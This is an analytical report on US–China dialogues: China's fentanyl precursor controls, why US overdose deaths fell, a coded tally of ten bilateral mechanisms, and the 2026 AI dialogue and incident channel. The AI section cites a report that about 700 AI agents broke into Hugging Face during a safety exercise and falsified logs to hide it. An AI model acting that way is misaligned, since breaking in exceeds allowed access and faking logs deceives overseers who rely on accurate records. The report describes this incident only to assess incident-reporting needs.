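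The table shows how China's controls moved from the finished drug to its ingredients.

| Date in force | What China controlled | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The two closest precursors | UN listing of both, March 2017 |
| May 2019 | All fentanyl-related substances, as a class | Trump and Xi in Buenos Aires |
| September 2024 | Three more fentanyl precursors and four other chemicals | Working group's senior meeting |
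| July 2025 | Two more fentanyl precursors | UN listing in 2024; Geneva tariff truce |
| November 2025 | Exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico | Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea |
| May 2026 | Exports of three more to the same countries | Trump and Xi in Beijing |
| September 2026 | Exports of further chemicals | Trump and Xi's September summit |

China's 2024 and 2025 scheduling decisions count as outcomes, but the United Nations had already listed all five fentanyl precursors they covered, and China was bound by treaty to control them. The UN listed the first three in 2022, and China took more than two years to follow. The talks probably sped up controls that China was already obliged to adopt, and the suspension may have caused part of the delay.

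The working group also produced a few criminal cases. In June 2024 Chinese police announced the arrest of a man surnamed Tong on suspicion of laundering drug money, and the white paper lists his case as a joint US–China investigation. That November, American prosecutors announced charges against the chemical company Hubei Aoks and said Chinese police had told them of arrests there and of the company's dissolution. The Aoks case shows that Beijing could close down a supplier when it wanted to, though Liu warns against generalising from it.

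Money laundering connects the cartels with their suppliers. A cartel has dollars in cash that it cannot easily bank. A wealthy person in China may want dollars abroad but face strict limits on taking money out of the country. A broker gives that person the cartel's dollars, collects the equivalent in Chinese currency inside China, and can then pay a chemical supplier there without sending money across a border. In 2024, American banks and other financial firms reported about $1.4 billion in transactions they suspected were linked to fentanyl. Mexico and China were the foreign countries named most often in those reports, though a suspicious transaction is not proof of a crime.

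Washington cut back some of its own capacity in 2024, when the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou. The DEA kept its offices in Beijing and Hong Kong.

### The fentanyl tariffs

On 1 February 2025 Trump ordered a 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods, accusing Beijing of failing to stop precursor suppliers and money launderers. He raised it to 20 percent in March. Canada and Mexico, which faced similar tariffs, responded with new measures against drugs. China took no further counternarcotics action and imposed tariffs of its own, according to Brookings (2025).

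China did not formally suspend cooperation this time, although it said the tariffs had "dealt a heavy blow" to it. In June 2025, with the 20 percent tariff still in force, China announced that it would schedule the last two UN-listed fentanyl precursors. The tariff had not stopped China from acting. It may have prompted the decision, or China may only have been meeting a treaty obligation during a truce in the wider dispute.

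The two presidents made an explicit exchange in Busan at the end of October. Trump halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 percent, and the White House announced that China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly control exports of others "to all destinations in the world". In November China began requiring licences to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico.

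China introduced the new licensing rule within about two weeks, but it was narrower than the White House had suggested. The rule let officials block a shipment but did not require them to. It also covered exports of the 13 chemicals only to listed countries, so a trafficker could try to order through a broker elsewhere. The White House may have been counting China's older permit system, which already covered exports of scheduled precursors to every country.

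The American half of the exchange soon ran into legal trouble because Trump had based the tariff on a law that gives presidents powers in a national emergency. Two lower courts ruled against him in 2025 but left the tariff in place during the appeals, and the Supreme Court struck it down in February 2026. The administration told Beijing it expected to restore equivalent duties under another law, according to Japan Today's *China makes arrests on fentanyl networks but U.S. wants convictions*. In May, The Spokesman-Review's *China restricts chemical exports to U.S. in fentanyl crackdown* described a 10 percent fentanyl tariff as still in place, so the administration may have replaced the original tariff by then.

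China kept its export controls after the ruling and added to them in May and September 2026. If the tariff had been its only reason to cooperate, it could have stopped in February. But a replacement tariff was likely, and Beijing wanted both summits to go well.

### Arrests and convictions in 2026

By 2026 American officials were asking China for convictions. In March China announced that a campaign in Hubei province had led to seven arrests and unspecified "criminal compulsory measures" against 12 more people. Until then it had mostly published warnings to industry and taken down websites. An American official welcomed the news but said Washington wanted "seizures and convictions, not just arrests".

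In August, a Chinese court convicted two men of trafficking precursor chemicals abroad. The DEA had supplied the information in 2023, so the case took about three years.

The most prominent joint case followed in September. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026), American officials gave China information on two suspects in May, and police in Hebei province and elsewhere arrested 21 people in mid-August. The FBI credited a working group on drugs that it had formed with China's Ministry of Public Security in January. The case was a success for police cooperation, but it gave Americans little information about fentanyl because it involved ingredients for synthetic cannabinoids, which the buyers allegedly sold in American prisons.

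The chemicals in the case were also unscheduled. China's state broadcaster, CCTV News, presented this as a sign that China was willing to go beyond its lists of controlled chemicals to help the United States. The case undermines the old claim that Chinese police could do nothing about unscheduled chemicals, at least when they can link the seller to illegal drug production.

These cases are progress, but they are few for such a large chemical industry. CCTV News counted three joint drug investigations in the first nine months of 2026. Liu wants Congress to judge China by licence refusals, customs seizures, prosecutions and blocked payments. China has published only scattered examples of these, so outsiders can check its rules much more easily than its enforcement.

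### Why American deaths fell

American deaths from synthetic opioids fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 37,393, about half the 2023 total. If China's controls caused much of this decline, they would be among the most valuable results of any US–China dialogue.

The strongest argument for a Chinese role comes from *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The paper proposes that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", began in mid- or late 2023. DEA figures show that the purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25 percent in 2023 to 11 percent by the end of 2024, and seizures also fell. Drug users on Reddit began to complain much more often of a "drought".

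Deaths also fell in Canada, where local criminals make most of the fentanyl and Mexican cartels supply little of it. Producers in both Mexico and Canada relied on Chinese precursors, so a precursor shortage could explain why deaths fell in both the US and Canada. The DEA has reported that some Chinese companies were wary of supplying controlled precursors and that many Mexican producers were struggling to get them.

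In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument region by region. If purity drove deaths, deaths should have risen when the drug became stronger. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the DEA's national purity figure doubled, but the monthly death rate fell by 45 percent in the Midwest, 20 percent in the Northeast and 15 percent in the South. It rose only in the West, by 9 percent.

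In the following year purity and deaths fell together. But any two things that fall at the same time will appear to be related, so the team used a statistical model to remove the long-term trends and check whether an unexpected change in purity in one month went with an unexpected change in deaths. They found a clear link only in the Northeast and Midwest. They also compared the raw death rates with inflation and consumer confidence, which cannot plausibly cause overdoses, and found stronger correlations than the one reported in *Science*.

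This is a serious problem for the purity evidence, but it does not rule out a shortage. Each period in the study lasted only 12 to 15 months, which makes a real effect hard to detect. The DEA had also shifted its testing towards large wholesale seizures in 2023 and 2024, so its figures may be a poor guide to what people bought on the street in either period. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* provides some evidence of a weaker supply, using patients' test results, which do not depend on what the police seize.

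Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, instead measured supply by fentanyl's share of drug seizures. That share fell from 28.8 to 23.2 percent as deaths halved, and they associated this with only 9.2 percent of the fall in deaths. Their measure doesn't distinguish weak fentanyl from strong, so it would miss much of the disruption that Vangelov and colleagues describe.

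Changes among people who use drugs may also help explain the fall in deaths. Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues (2025), in *Why have overdose deaths decreased?*, argue that fewer Americans were taking opioids, partly because doctors prescribed fewer of them and partly because so many users had died. They also suggest that fentanyl had "saturated" the market, replacing nearly all the heroin, so few users were left to make the dangerous switch from heroin to fentanyl. Saturation better explains why deaths stopped rising than why they fell by half, but the shrinking number of users could account for some of the fall.

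Cities and states also handed out more naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, and some dealers mixed fentanyl with sedatives that led people to use it less often. Peter Reuter, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, doubts that naloxone could explain the numbers, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews. He also sees little evidence of falling demand, because prices have not dropped.

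Price data do not settle the question, though. A shortage alone should have raised street prices, but Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026) reports that they did not rise. Supply and demand may have fallen together. Or dealers may have kept the price of a bag the same and put less fentanyl in it, which would have raised the price per gram of fentanyl.

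Neither the civil war inside Mexico's Sinaloa cartel nor Trump's tariffs can have started the decline in deaths, though both may have helped to sustain it. The civil war began in September 2024, more than a year after deaths started to fall, and the tariffs came later still.

The same test counts against the official cooperation. Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, while China's suspension was still in force, and the working group did not meet until January 2024. China says it campaigned against fentanyl and tightened export inspections in 2023, and American prosecutors charged three Chinese chemical companies that June. If a Chinese crackdown did start the shortage, Beijing probably began the crackdown without a working dialogue, perhaps to prepare for better relations. The talks could have helped prolong the shortage. Jonathan Caulkins, who also co-wrote the *Science* paper, is puzzled that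 traffickers have not found another source of precursors.

A supply disruption probably contributed to the fall in deaths, and Chinese action may have contributed to the disruption, but nobody has shown how many lives the talks saved.

### What Beijing's cooperation depends on

In *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis*, Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies organised crime at the Brookings Institution, argues that China treats drug enforcement as a favour. She says it helps countries with which it has or wants good relations, withholds help from others, and "expects to receive tangible paybacks". In her view, China's suspension of cooperation in 2022 was its normal practice.

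Beijing says it helps out of a sense of international responsibility, although American demand is the main cause of the crisis. It says it is committed to cooperation based on "equality and mutual respect", and it objects to sanctions and pressure. Liu partly agrees. She blames American demand and overprescription as well as Chinese suppliers, and cites the State Department's statement that it has no evidence that China's government deliberately directs drug shipments to the United States.

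Felbab-Brown's account explains the dates better. Most of China's new controls since 2018 came within months of a meeting between the presidents, and several within weeks. China stopped cooperating because of a dispute over Taiwan, which had nothing to do with drugs. China's objection to pressure also implies that its help depends partly on how Washington behaves.

Her account fits less well with June 2025, when China scheduled precursors despite the tariffs. China had a treaty obligation to do that, so its help may be most dependable where it has obligations to parties other than the United States. Zha, in *Synthetic opioids management in Sino–American relations*, argues from the Chinese side that drug cooperation should stay the same whatever happens in trade, but neither government has followed that advice.

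## How often the dialogues delivered and how often they stopped

Most of the ten mechanisms have a mixed history, like the fentanyl talks. Nine delivered something on a loose definition, but only three did on a strict one. Nine also stopped at least once, typically after about four years.

### The coding rule

These figures count mechanisms rather than promises. Nobody has published a full tally of promises kept and broken, and officials can make a list of promises as long as they like. For example, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the S&ED's 2013 round the most fruitful up to then and credited it with 178 outcomes.

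Like the NCAFP spreadsheets on the S&ED, the rule treats each question separately, so it distinguishes whether something happened from whether the talks caused it.

1. A successor on the same subject counts as the same mechanism. The Comprehensive Dialogue counts separately because it had a different structure and partly different chairs.
2. A mechanism delivered, loosely, if at least one of its commitments led to an outcome that public evidence confirms, even a late one. A promise to meet again does not count.
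3. It delivered strictly if three more things are true. People outside the talks can confirm the outcome, the outcome did more than undo a recent quarrel, and the timing and motives suggest that the talks brought it about or brought it forward.
4. A stop is either a suspension or a lapse. A mechanism counts as lapsed if a new administration lets it drop or more than two years pass without a formal meeting. One missed meeting is not a stop.

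In the table, the number in brackets is roughly how many years a mechanism ran up to November 2026, excluding interruptions. A question mark marks a doubtful coding.

| Mechanism | Years active | Stops | Trigger of each stop | Best-documented outcome | Evidence that the talks caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCCT | 1983–2016 (33) | 1 | New US administration, 2017 | Court interpretation on online piracy | Weak: US officials' word |
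| Human rights dialogue | 1990–2015 (13) | 5? | Unclear, 1995; embassy bombing, 1999; UN resolution, 2004; Dalai Lama's meeting with Obama, 2014?; unclear, after 2015 | Answers about most of 50 prisoners | Good for the answers, weak for later releases |
| Military safety talks and lines | 1998–2026 (26) | 3? | Taiwan arms sales, 2008 and 2010; Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Rules for encounters at sea and in the air | Good for the rules, weak for safer flying |
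| SED, then S&ED | 2006–2016 (10) | 1 | New US administration, 2017 | Satellite collision warning link | Good, but from a single audit |
| Climate groups | 2013–2024 (7) | 3 | New US administration, 2017; Pelosi's visit, 2022; new US administration, 2025 | Binding limit on HFCs | Good |
| Cyber group and agreement | 2013–2017 (3) | 2 | US indictments, 2014; decline of the Comprehensive Dialogue, 2017 | Channel for reporting cybercrime | Good, but its use rests on Chinese figures |
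| Comprehensive Dialogue | 2017–2018 (2) | 1 | Trade dispute | American beef admitted | Fair: brought forward |
| Fentanyl cooperation | 2018–2026 (7) | 1 | Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Control of all fentanyl-related drugs | Good |
| Phase One | 2020–2026? (7) | 0? | None announced | Revised patent and trade secret rules | Fair: influenced the details |
| Economic groups, then boards | 2023–2026 (3) | 1 | New US administration, 2025 | Tariff cuts after Geneva | Strong, but they undid a recent increase |

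### Where the coding is doubtful

The human rights dialogue is the hardest to classify. The cause of its four-year gap after January 1995 is unclear, and its end may have been another suspension rather than a lapse.

The table counts three stops in the military talks. Pacific Forum's *Trump's Return Scrambles Outlook* (2024) describes the maritime meetings as regular from 1998 until August 2022, which would mean only one stop. The table includes stops in 2008 and 2010 because China's announcements in those years covered military contacts in general. It leaves out the 1999 halt because China announced it only for high-level exchanges.

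The S&ED is better described as having lapsed, because the two presidents replaced it with a new framework and neither was protesting about anything, although South China Morning Post's *How have US-China talks failed and succeeded in recent years?* says the Trump administration suspended it. The table may omit an earlier stop in the JCCT, because Washington restricted high-level contacts after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. The table lists no stop for Phase One because neither government has withdrawn, but outsiders do not know whether its consultation offices still meet.

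The cyber mechanism narrowly fails even the loose test of delivery, because only Chinese participants have said how much anyone used the reporting channel. The military talks narrowly pass it, because both governments describe exchanges that the 2014 agreements called for.

### The calculations

Nine of the ten mechanisms pass the loose test for delivery. Accepting the Chinese figures on cybercrime would raise the count to ten, and not counting the military talks as a pass would lower it to eight.

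The loose test is very easy to pass, however, because a mechanism needs only one success among all its promises. Suppose that just one promise in fifty ever led to anything, and that each promise succeeded or failed independently. A body with the JCCT's 184 commitments would still have a 98 percent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.98¹⁸⁴ ≈ 0.98

Three mechanisms, or 30 percent, pass the strict test. The climate groups pass because of the HFC limit, fentanyl cooperation because of the control of the whole class of drugs, and the Comprehensive Dialogue because of the beef agreement. The beef agreement is a marginal case because negotiators had almost finished it before the two presidents met, and without it the count falls to two. Two other mechanisms narrowly fail. The satellite link fails only because all the evidence comes from one audit, and Phase One's patent and trade secret reforms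 fail because China wanted stronger protection anyway. Counting both would raise the total to five.

**Stops.** Nine of the ten stopped at least once. Altogether there were 18 stops, nine suspensions and nine lapses.

**Revival.** Four of the nine dialogues that stopped (44 percent) later resumed on the same subject with much the same agencies: the human rights, military, climate and fentanyl talks. The cyber and economic talks returned in a different form, and including them brings the total to six (67 percent). The economic talks became a series of negotiations between senior officials in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, according to China Daily. If the Comprehensive Dialogue counts as a revival of the two cabinet dialogues before it, the total is eight. The revival rate therefore depends mostly on how much a dialogue can change and still count as revived.

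**Life before the first stop.** In years, from shortest to longest, the mechanisms ran as follows before they first stopped:

- Cyber, 1.1
- Economic groups, 1.4
- Comprehensive Dialogue, 1.6
- Fentanyl, 3.7
- Climate, 3.8
- Human rights, 4.1
- Phase One, at least 6.8
- SED and S&ED, 10.1
- Military safety, 10.8
- JCCT, 33

The median is just under four years, halfway between the figures for climate and human rights. Most of the doubtful codings hardly change it. It is still about four years if the JCCT first stopped in 1989, or if Phase One lapsed when its purchase targets expired. It rises to just over five if the 1995 gap in the human rights dialogue does not count.

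The ten mechanisms ran for a combined total of about 110 years and stopped 18 times. That is 0.16 stops a year, or about one every six years of operation.

Dialogues have stopped about three times as often since 2013, the year Xi became president. Before then, there were five stops in about 61 years of combined operation, or one every 12 years. Since then, there have been 13 in about 49 years, or one every four. At the recent rate, a running mechanism has a little under one chance in four of stopping in any given year. The Diplomat (2023) describes a similar reversal in high-level visits and meetings, which grew steadily in the 2000s and early 2010s and then fell sharply from the middle of Trump's first term. The recent rate is the better starting estimate for a new dialogue, although it rests on fewer years.

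### Suspensions usually end, and lapses often do not

China announced all nine suspensions. After each one, the two governments later resumed talks on the subject, though cyber talks resumed in a different form. The median wait was around 16 months. The shortest was three months, for climate talks, which resumed in November 2022, and the longest was four years, for the human rights dialogue, which met again in 2008.

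Only two of the nine lapses clearly ended in a revival: the human rights dialogue's lapse in 1995 and the climate group's lapse in 2017. The 2025 economic talks are a third revival if talks that resume in a different form count. Some of the recent lapses may still end. If China suspended the human rights dialogue in 2016, as Kamm says, then one suspension has never ended.

The pattern makes sense because a government that suspends talks can offer to resume them in exchange for something at the next summit. But when a dialogue lapses, often no one in either government is responsible for restarting it. In July 2021, more than four years after the S&ED ended, Treasury Secretary Yellen and her staff had no plans to revive the regular economic dialogue, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the South China Morning Post.

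### Why ten cases mean less than they seem

Even if the ten mechanisms were independent, they would be too few to estimate the rate of strict delivery precisely. Three strict deliveries out of ten give a 95 percent interval of 11 to 60 percent, which is the range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced that count. Strict delivery could therefore be rare or happen more often than not.

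The mechanisms were not independent either. More than half of the 18 stops came from only four events:

- January 2017, when a new administration took office, ended the JCCT, the S&ED and the first climate group.
- August 2022, when China responded to Pelosi's visit, halted the military, climate and fentanyl talks.
- January 2025, when Trump returned, ended the second climate group and the economic groups.
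- The decline of the Comprehensive Dialogue in 2017 and 2018 took the cybercrime talks with it.

The other eight stops happened separately, so there were 12 distinct events. The third event affected much more than these ten mechanisms. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the second Trump administration reduced or ended the role of many bodies that had carried out China policy, including the technology directorate of the White House's National Security Council.

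The table shows how the ranges widen when linked stops count as one event.

| Measure | Result | Range if every case is independent | Range if linked stops count as one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms that stopped | 9 of 10 | 60 to 98 percent | 53 to 98 percent |
| Stops per year of operation | 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.27 |

In the first row, the JCCT, the S&ED and the climate group all first stopped in January 2017. Counting the three as one leaves eight cases, seven of which stopped.

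The second row uses a rule of thumb. If stops occur independently, the uncertainty in their number is about twice its square root, which gives 18 ± 8.5. If stops come in clusters, we square the number of stops in each event, add the squares, and take twice the square root of the sum. Two events had three stops each, two had two and eight had one, so the sum is 9 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 8 = 34 and the uncertainty is 11.7. The true rate could then be anywhere from one stop every 17 years to one every four.

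Even a count of 12 events may be too high, because some of them share a cause. Trump took office in both of the changes of administration that ended several dialogues. Obama widened the dialogue he inherited in 2009, and Biden kept Phase One in force in 2021. The evidence that new American administrations end dialogues is therefore largely evidence about Trump. Similarly, three of the events were Chinese protests over Taiwan, so the rate of suspensions depends heavily on how often the two countries quarrel over Taiwan.

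### Dollar's scorecard

The closest thing to an independent check comes from David Dollar, who attended the first five S&ED rounds as the US Treasury's representative in Beijing. In *Diplomacy*, he judges how far China moved on eight issues Washington pressed during the Bush and Obama years.

| Dollar's verdict | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Better than expected | Currency and trade imbalances; climate change; nuclear non-proliferation |
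| About as expected | Intellectual property; development aid |
| Failure | Market access; the South China Sea; democracy and human rights |

Dollar's three successes out of eight, or 38 percent, are close to the 30 percent for strict delivery partly by coincidence, because the two counts measure different things. Dollar compares China's behaviour with what an informed observer could have expected, and does not have to show that a particular dialogue caused it. Three of his eight subjects (non-proliferation, development aid and the South China Sea) are also mostly outside the ten mechanisms.

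The sharpest disagreement is over the currency, which Dollar calls the biggest and most surprising success. The Americans had argued that China could realistically cut its external surplus from nearly 10 percent of GDP to 4 percent, and by 2018 it was close to zero. Dollar accepts that the financial crisis caused the initial fall, but argues that the surplus stayed down because Beijing let its currency rise and spent more on health, education and safety nets. That is a good reason to doubt that the crisis explains the whole decline, but it doesn't show how much of the policy came from American persuasion. Accepting his account in full would add the S&ED to the strict deliveries.

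Dollar argues that dialogues succeed only when China sees the goal as clearly in its own interest and a multilateral body reinforces the bilateral talks. In his view, Washington "cannot have much hope" of changing Chinese behaviour if its request does not fit into a multilateral agreement.

The HFC limit fits Dollar's account very well, since the Montreal Protocol turned a vague understanding between two presidents into binding law. The other two strict deliveries don't fit it. No treaty required China to control fentanyl-related drugs as a class, and China had little fentanyl problem of its own. The beef deal was bilateral. Multilateral bodies don't guarantee success either. China's talks on joining the WTO's procurement agreement have gone on for 18 years, and Dollar notes that foreign firms were still shut out years after the United States won a WTO case on electronic payments.

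His first condition explains past results persuasively but is hard to use for prediction. He thinks opening more industries would have clearly benefited China's economy, yet he lists market access among the failures. The condition depends on how China's leaders see their interest, and outsiders often learn that only when Beijing acts. A forecast would need evidence of China's motives from before the talks, such as the five-year plan that already required Chinese officials to control HFCs.

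A multilateral setting may do more to preserve an outcome than to keep the talks going. In November 2024 the United States, China and Azerbaijan held a summit on methane and other gases at the UN climate conference, according to Pacific Forum. The bilateral climate group lapsed two months later, but China's HFC limit stayed in force.

### What goes with delivery

All three strict deliveries were checkable acts that the Chinese government could decide on at home and publish. It accepted a treaty limit, put a class of drugs on a legal list and admitted a product. The test itself partly explains this pattern, since a vague promise that China quietly kept would never pass. Being checkable also doesn't guarantee delivery, as China missed Phase One's purchase targets by a wide margin even though they were the easiest promises to check.

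Other countries also had **leverage** over China in these cases. Trump was threatening China's trade in 2017 and had imposed tariffs by the time Xi made the fentanyl promise. Countries that bought Chinese air conditioners were considering restrictions on HFCs. Pressure seems to work best when it is used to get a single decision. It did much less to secure purchases over two years, or to help prisoners after Congress gave up its yearly vote on China's trade status.

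**Shared interest** is associated with more modest results. The satellite link, the cybercrime channel and the contact lists for bank failures all served both governments, and none required China to give up a policy. Such channels don't score better only because the evidence about their use is weak.

**Narrow scope** matters more in the promise than in the framework that produces it. Beef, for example, was a narrow item in one of the broadest frameworks the two governments ever set up.

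All three strict deliveries also began with a meeting between the presidents, at Sunnylands in 2013, Mar-a-Lago in 2017 and Buenos Aires in 2018. Officials were indispensable in working out the details, but no regular round of talks produced a comparable change. Presidential promises sometimes fail too, though. Dollar recalls that Xi promised Obama not to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and that China's military built up its positions there soon afterwards.

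### What goes with survival

The three mechanisms that produced a strict delivery first stopped after 1.6, 3.7 and 3.8 years. The four that ran longest before their first stop (the JCCT, the military talks, the S&ED and Phase One) produced none. With so few cases this could be chance, but a plausible reason is that a legal act remains in force after officials stop meeting, so it does not need a durable dialogue, whereas a warning channel is useful only while someone on the other side answers.

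Dialogues that cover many subjects seem less likely to be suspended. All nine suspensions affected talks on a single subject, and China never suspended one of the three cabinet-level dialogues. The SED met in December 2008, two months after China had cut military contacts over arms for Taiwan, and the S&ED met in 2010 after China had cut them again for the same reason. Ministers had too much other business to cancel their meetings, while withholding one set of military or human rights talks let China protest while giving up little. This pattern was not tested in August 2022, when China's protest was at its widest, because no cabinet-level dialogue existed then.

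But all three broad dialogues lapsed under Trump. A large dialogue is visibly associated with the administration that runs it, so it is vulnerable when a new one takes office. A narrow subject helps officials agree on something specific but also makes their talks easy to suspend.

### The talks that nobody studies

The ten mechanisms are included because they were prominent enough to produce fact sheets and attract news coverage and critics, so they are not a random sample. Many less prominent exchanges took place within or alongside them. One S&ED list held by the USC U.S.-China Institute includes cooperation against the smuggling of nuclear materials, a forum on illegal logging, a working group on corruption and a Chinese garden in Washington. NCAFP adds nuclear waste and wildlife trafficking, and Yicai Global mentions fisheries, forests and joint action against child pornography rings.

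The Innovation Dialogue, for example, had some documented results. It began in 2010 under the White House science office and China's science ministry, and GAO reports that a working group of officials and private experts followed up on its promises. When companies complained that Chinese tax breaks seemed to favour domestic firms, the two sides negotiated a new promise to review the tax breaks. A table of the best-known results leaves out this kind of modest, continuous work.

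Including such talks would probably raise the share of mechanisms that delivered something useful, since officials have little reason to continue an unpublicised technical exchange unless it helps them. The effect on the share that stopped is harder to guess. Politics can interrupt quiet talks too, and the exchanges China halted in August 2022 included legal assistance and cooperation against transnational crime. Quiet talks can also fade without an announcement. Yicai Global reported that the United States had heavily reduced its disease-control programme in China by the time Covid-19 appeared, and had sharply cut its epidemic prevention work there in 2019. A count of famous dialogues would not include that cut, though it may have mattered more than most of the stops in the table.

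## The AI dialogue and incident channel compared with the earlier cases

American and Chinese officials held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round seems to have followed. According to Asia Society, a senior director at the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. A regional department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The envoy's post disappeared after the change of administration, and Asia Society blames the loss of the channel mainly on how it was staffed.

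Later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It was a statement of principle, and outsiders cannot check whether either military follows it.

The current talks stem from the Beijing summit of May 2026. Beijing confirmed afterwards that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, and both feared misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first meeting took place in September, during the eighth round of the Bessent–He trade talks.

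### What the two governments announced

The presidents endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel at their Washington summit later that month. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese text published by Xinhua.

| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
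| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts are so similar that officials probably agreed on most of the wording. The White House said the presidents had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Neither text defines "incident" or says who will run the channel or when it will open.

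According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

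It is unclear whether the officials held their November meeting. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had set it for the 27th, but no other source confirms the date. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Korea Times had suggested that the promised "exchange" might mean the presidents' meeting. If so, the two governments kept to their timetable even if their AI officials did not meet.

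The accounts of Shenzhen also differ. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination against AI safety risks and says AI must remain under human control, but the article doesn't mention the dialogue or the channel. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would go well beyond the Lima understanding. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, so the evidence for it is one American official's word.

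### What is still undefined

The incident channel was not operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Until then, the governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

**Agencies.** Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and China's commerce ministry has placed it under the trade talks. Neither government has publicly named the office that would send or receive a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that the job would probably need its own technical staff.

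**Triggers.** In September Bessent said he wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable AI agents and hackers outside government, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Triolo suggests a warning when an AI agent gets into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce far more warnings than one limited to the harms Chan describes.

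A warning would be useful only if it specified which systems were affected and how to stop the attack. But those details could reveal a company's secrets or a weakness in its defences. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how the two governments protect such information.

### The closest earlier cases

The dialogue and the channel need separate comparisons because one can continue without the other. For example, the satellite warning link still existed at least four years after the S&ED ended.

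The AI dialogue most resembles the Bessent–He talks, since the same two men lead both. The 2013 cyber group is close in subject, because it also dealt with intrusions that one government blamed on the other. Trade officials can check a tariff cut in customs records, but much of what AI officials want to discuss happens inside companies. Washington is holding the talks while trying to keep its lead in AI. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, it signed an accord with nine partners that aims, among other things, to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology.

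The best comparisons for the AI channel are the two crisis telephone lines, the satellite link, the email address for reporting cybercrime and the contact lists for bank failures. The satellite link's best results are the least applicable to AI, because both governments could track objects in orbit themselves. A navy also knows when one of its own ships has been in a collision. An AI incident, however, may begin in a private company, and the government responsible for warning the other may not know about it.

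VOA cites a Reuters report that in 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Washington could not have warned anyone until the company had worked out what happened and told the government. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

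The bank-failure lists are a closer comparison, since banks, like AI companies, are private. But regulators already supervise large banks and can demand their records, so they would probably learn early about any problem they had to pass on. The cybercrime address also handled cases with private victims, but in most of them neither government was under suspicion. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. A similar problem of judging intent made the 2015 cyber agreement so hard to verify.

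### The dialogue's chances of survival

The estimate for the dialogue starts in September 2026 and uses the same rules for a stop as the count of the ten mechanisms. It combines two starting figures:

- **No stop at all.** Since 2013, the mechanisms have stopped about 0.265 times a year. At that rate, the chance of *t* years without a stop is e^(−0.265*t*), or 77 percent after one year, 45 percent after three and 27 percent after five. This is too pessimistic, because dialogues often restart.
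- **Running on the anniversary.** All ten mechanisms were running one year after they began, nine of ten after three years, and five of the nine that are old enough after five. This gives 100, 90 and 56 percent. It counts talks that had restarted in another form, and it includes the calmer decades before 2013, so it is too optimistic.

The table starts from the average of the two and then adjusts it. All figures are percentages, and the adjustments are percentage points.

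| Step | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 88 | 68 | 41 |
| Attached to cabinet-level talks | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Geneva precedent | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| Inauguration of January 2029 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| **Estimate** | **83** | **58** | **36** |
| Plausible range | 65–95 | 35–80 | 15–55 |

The first adjustment is upward because China has suspended talks on single subjects but never a cabinet-level dialogue. This matters less over five years, since all three earlier cabinet-level dialogues eventually lapsed.

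The Geneva talks lower the estimate because all ten earlier mechanisms lasted more than a year. Those mechanisms were chosen for their prominence, and a dialogue that ends after one meeting seldom becomes prominent.

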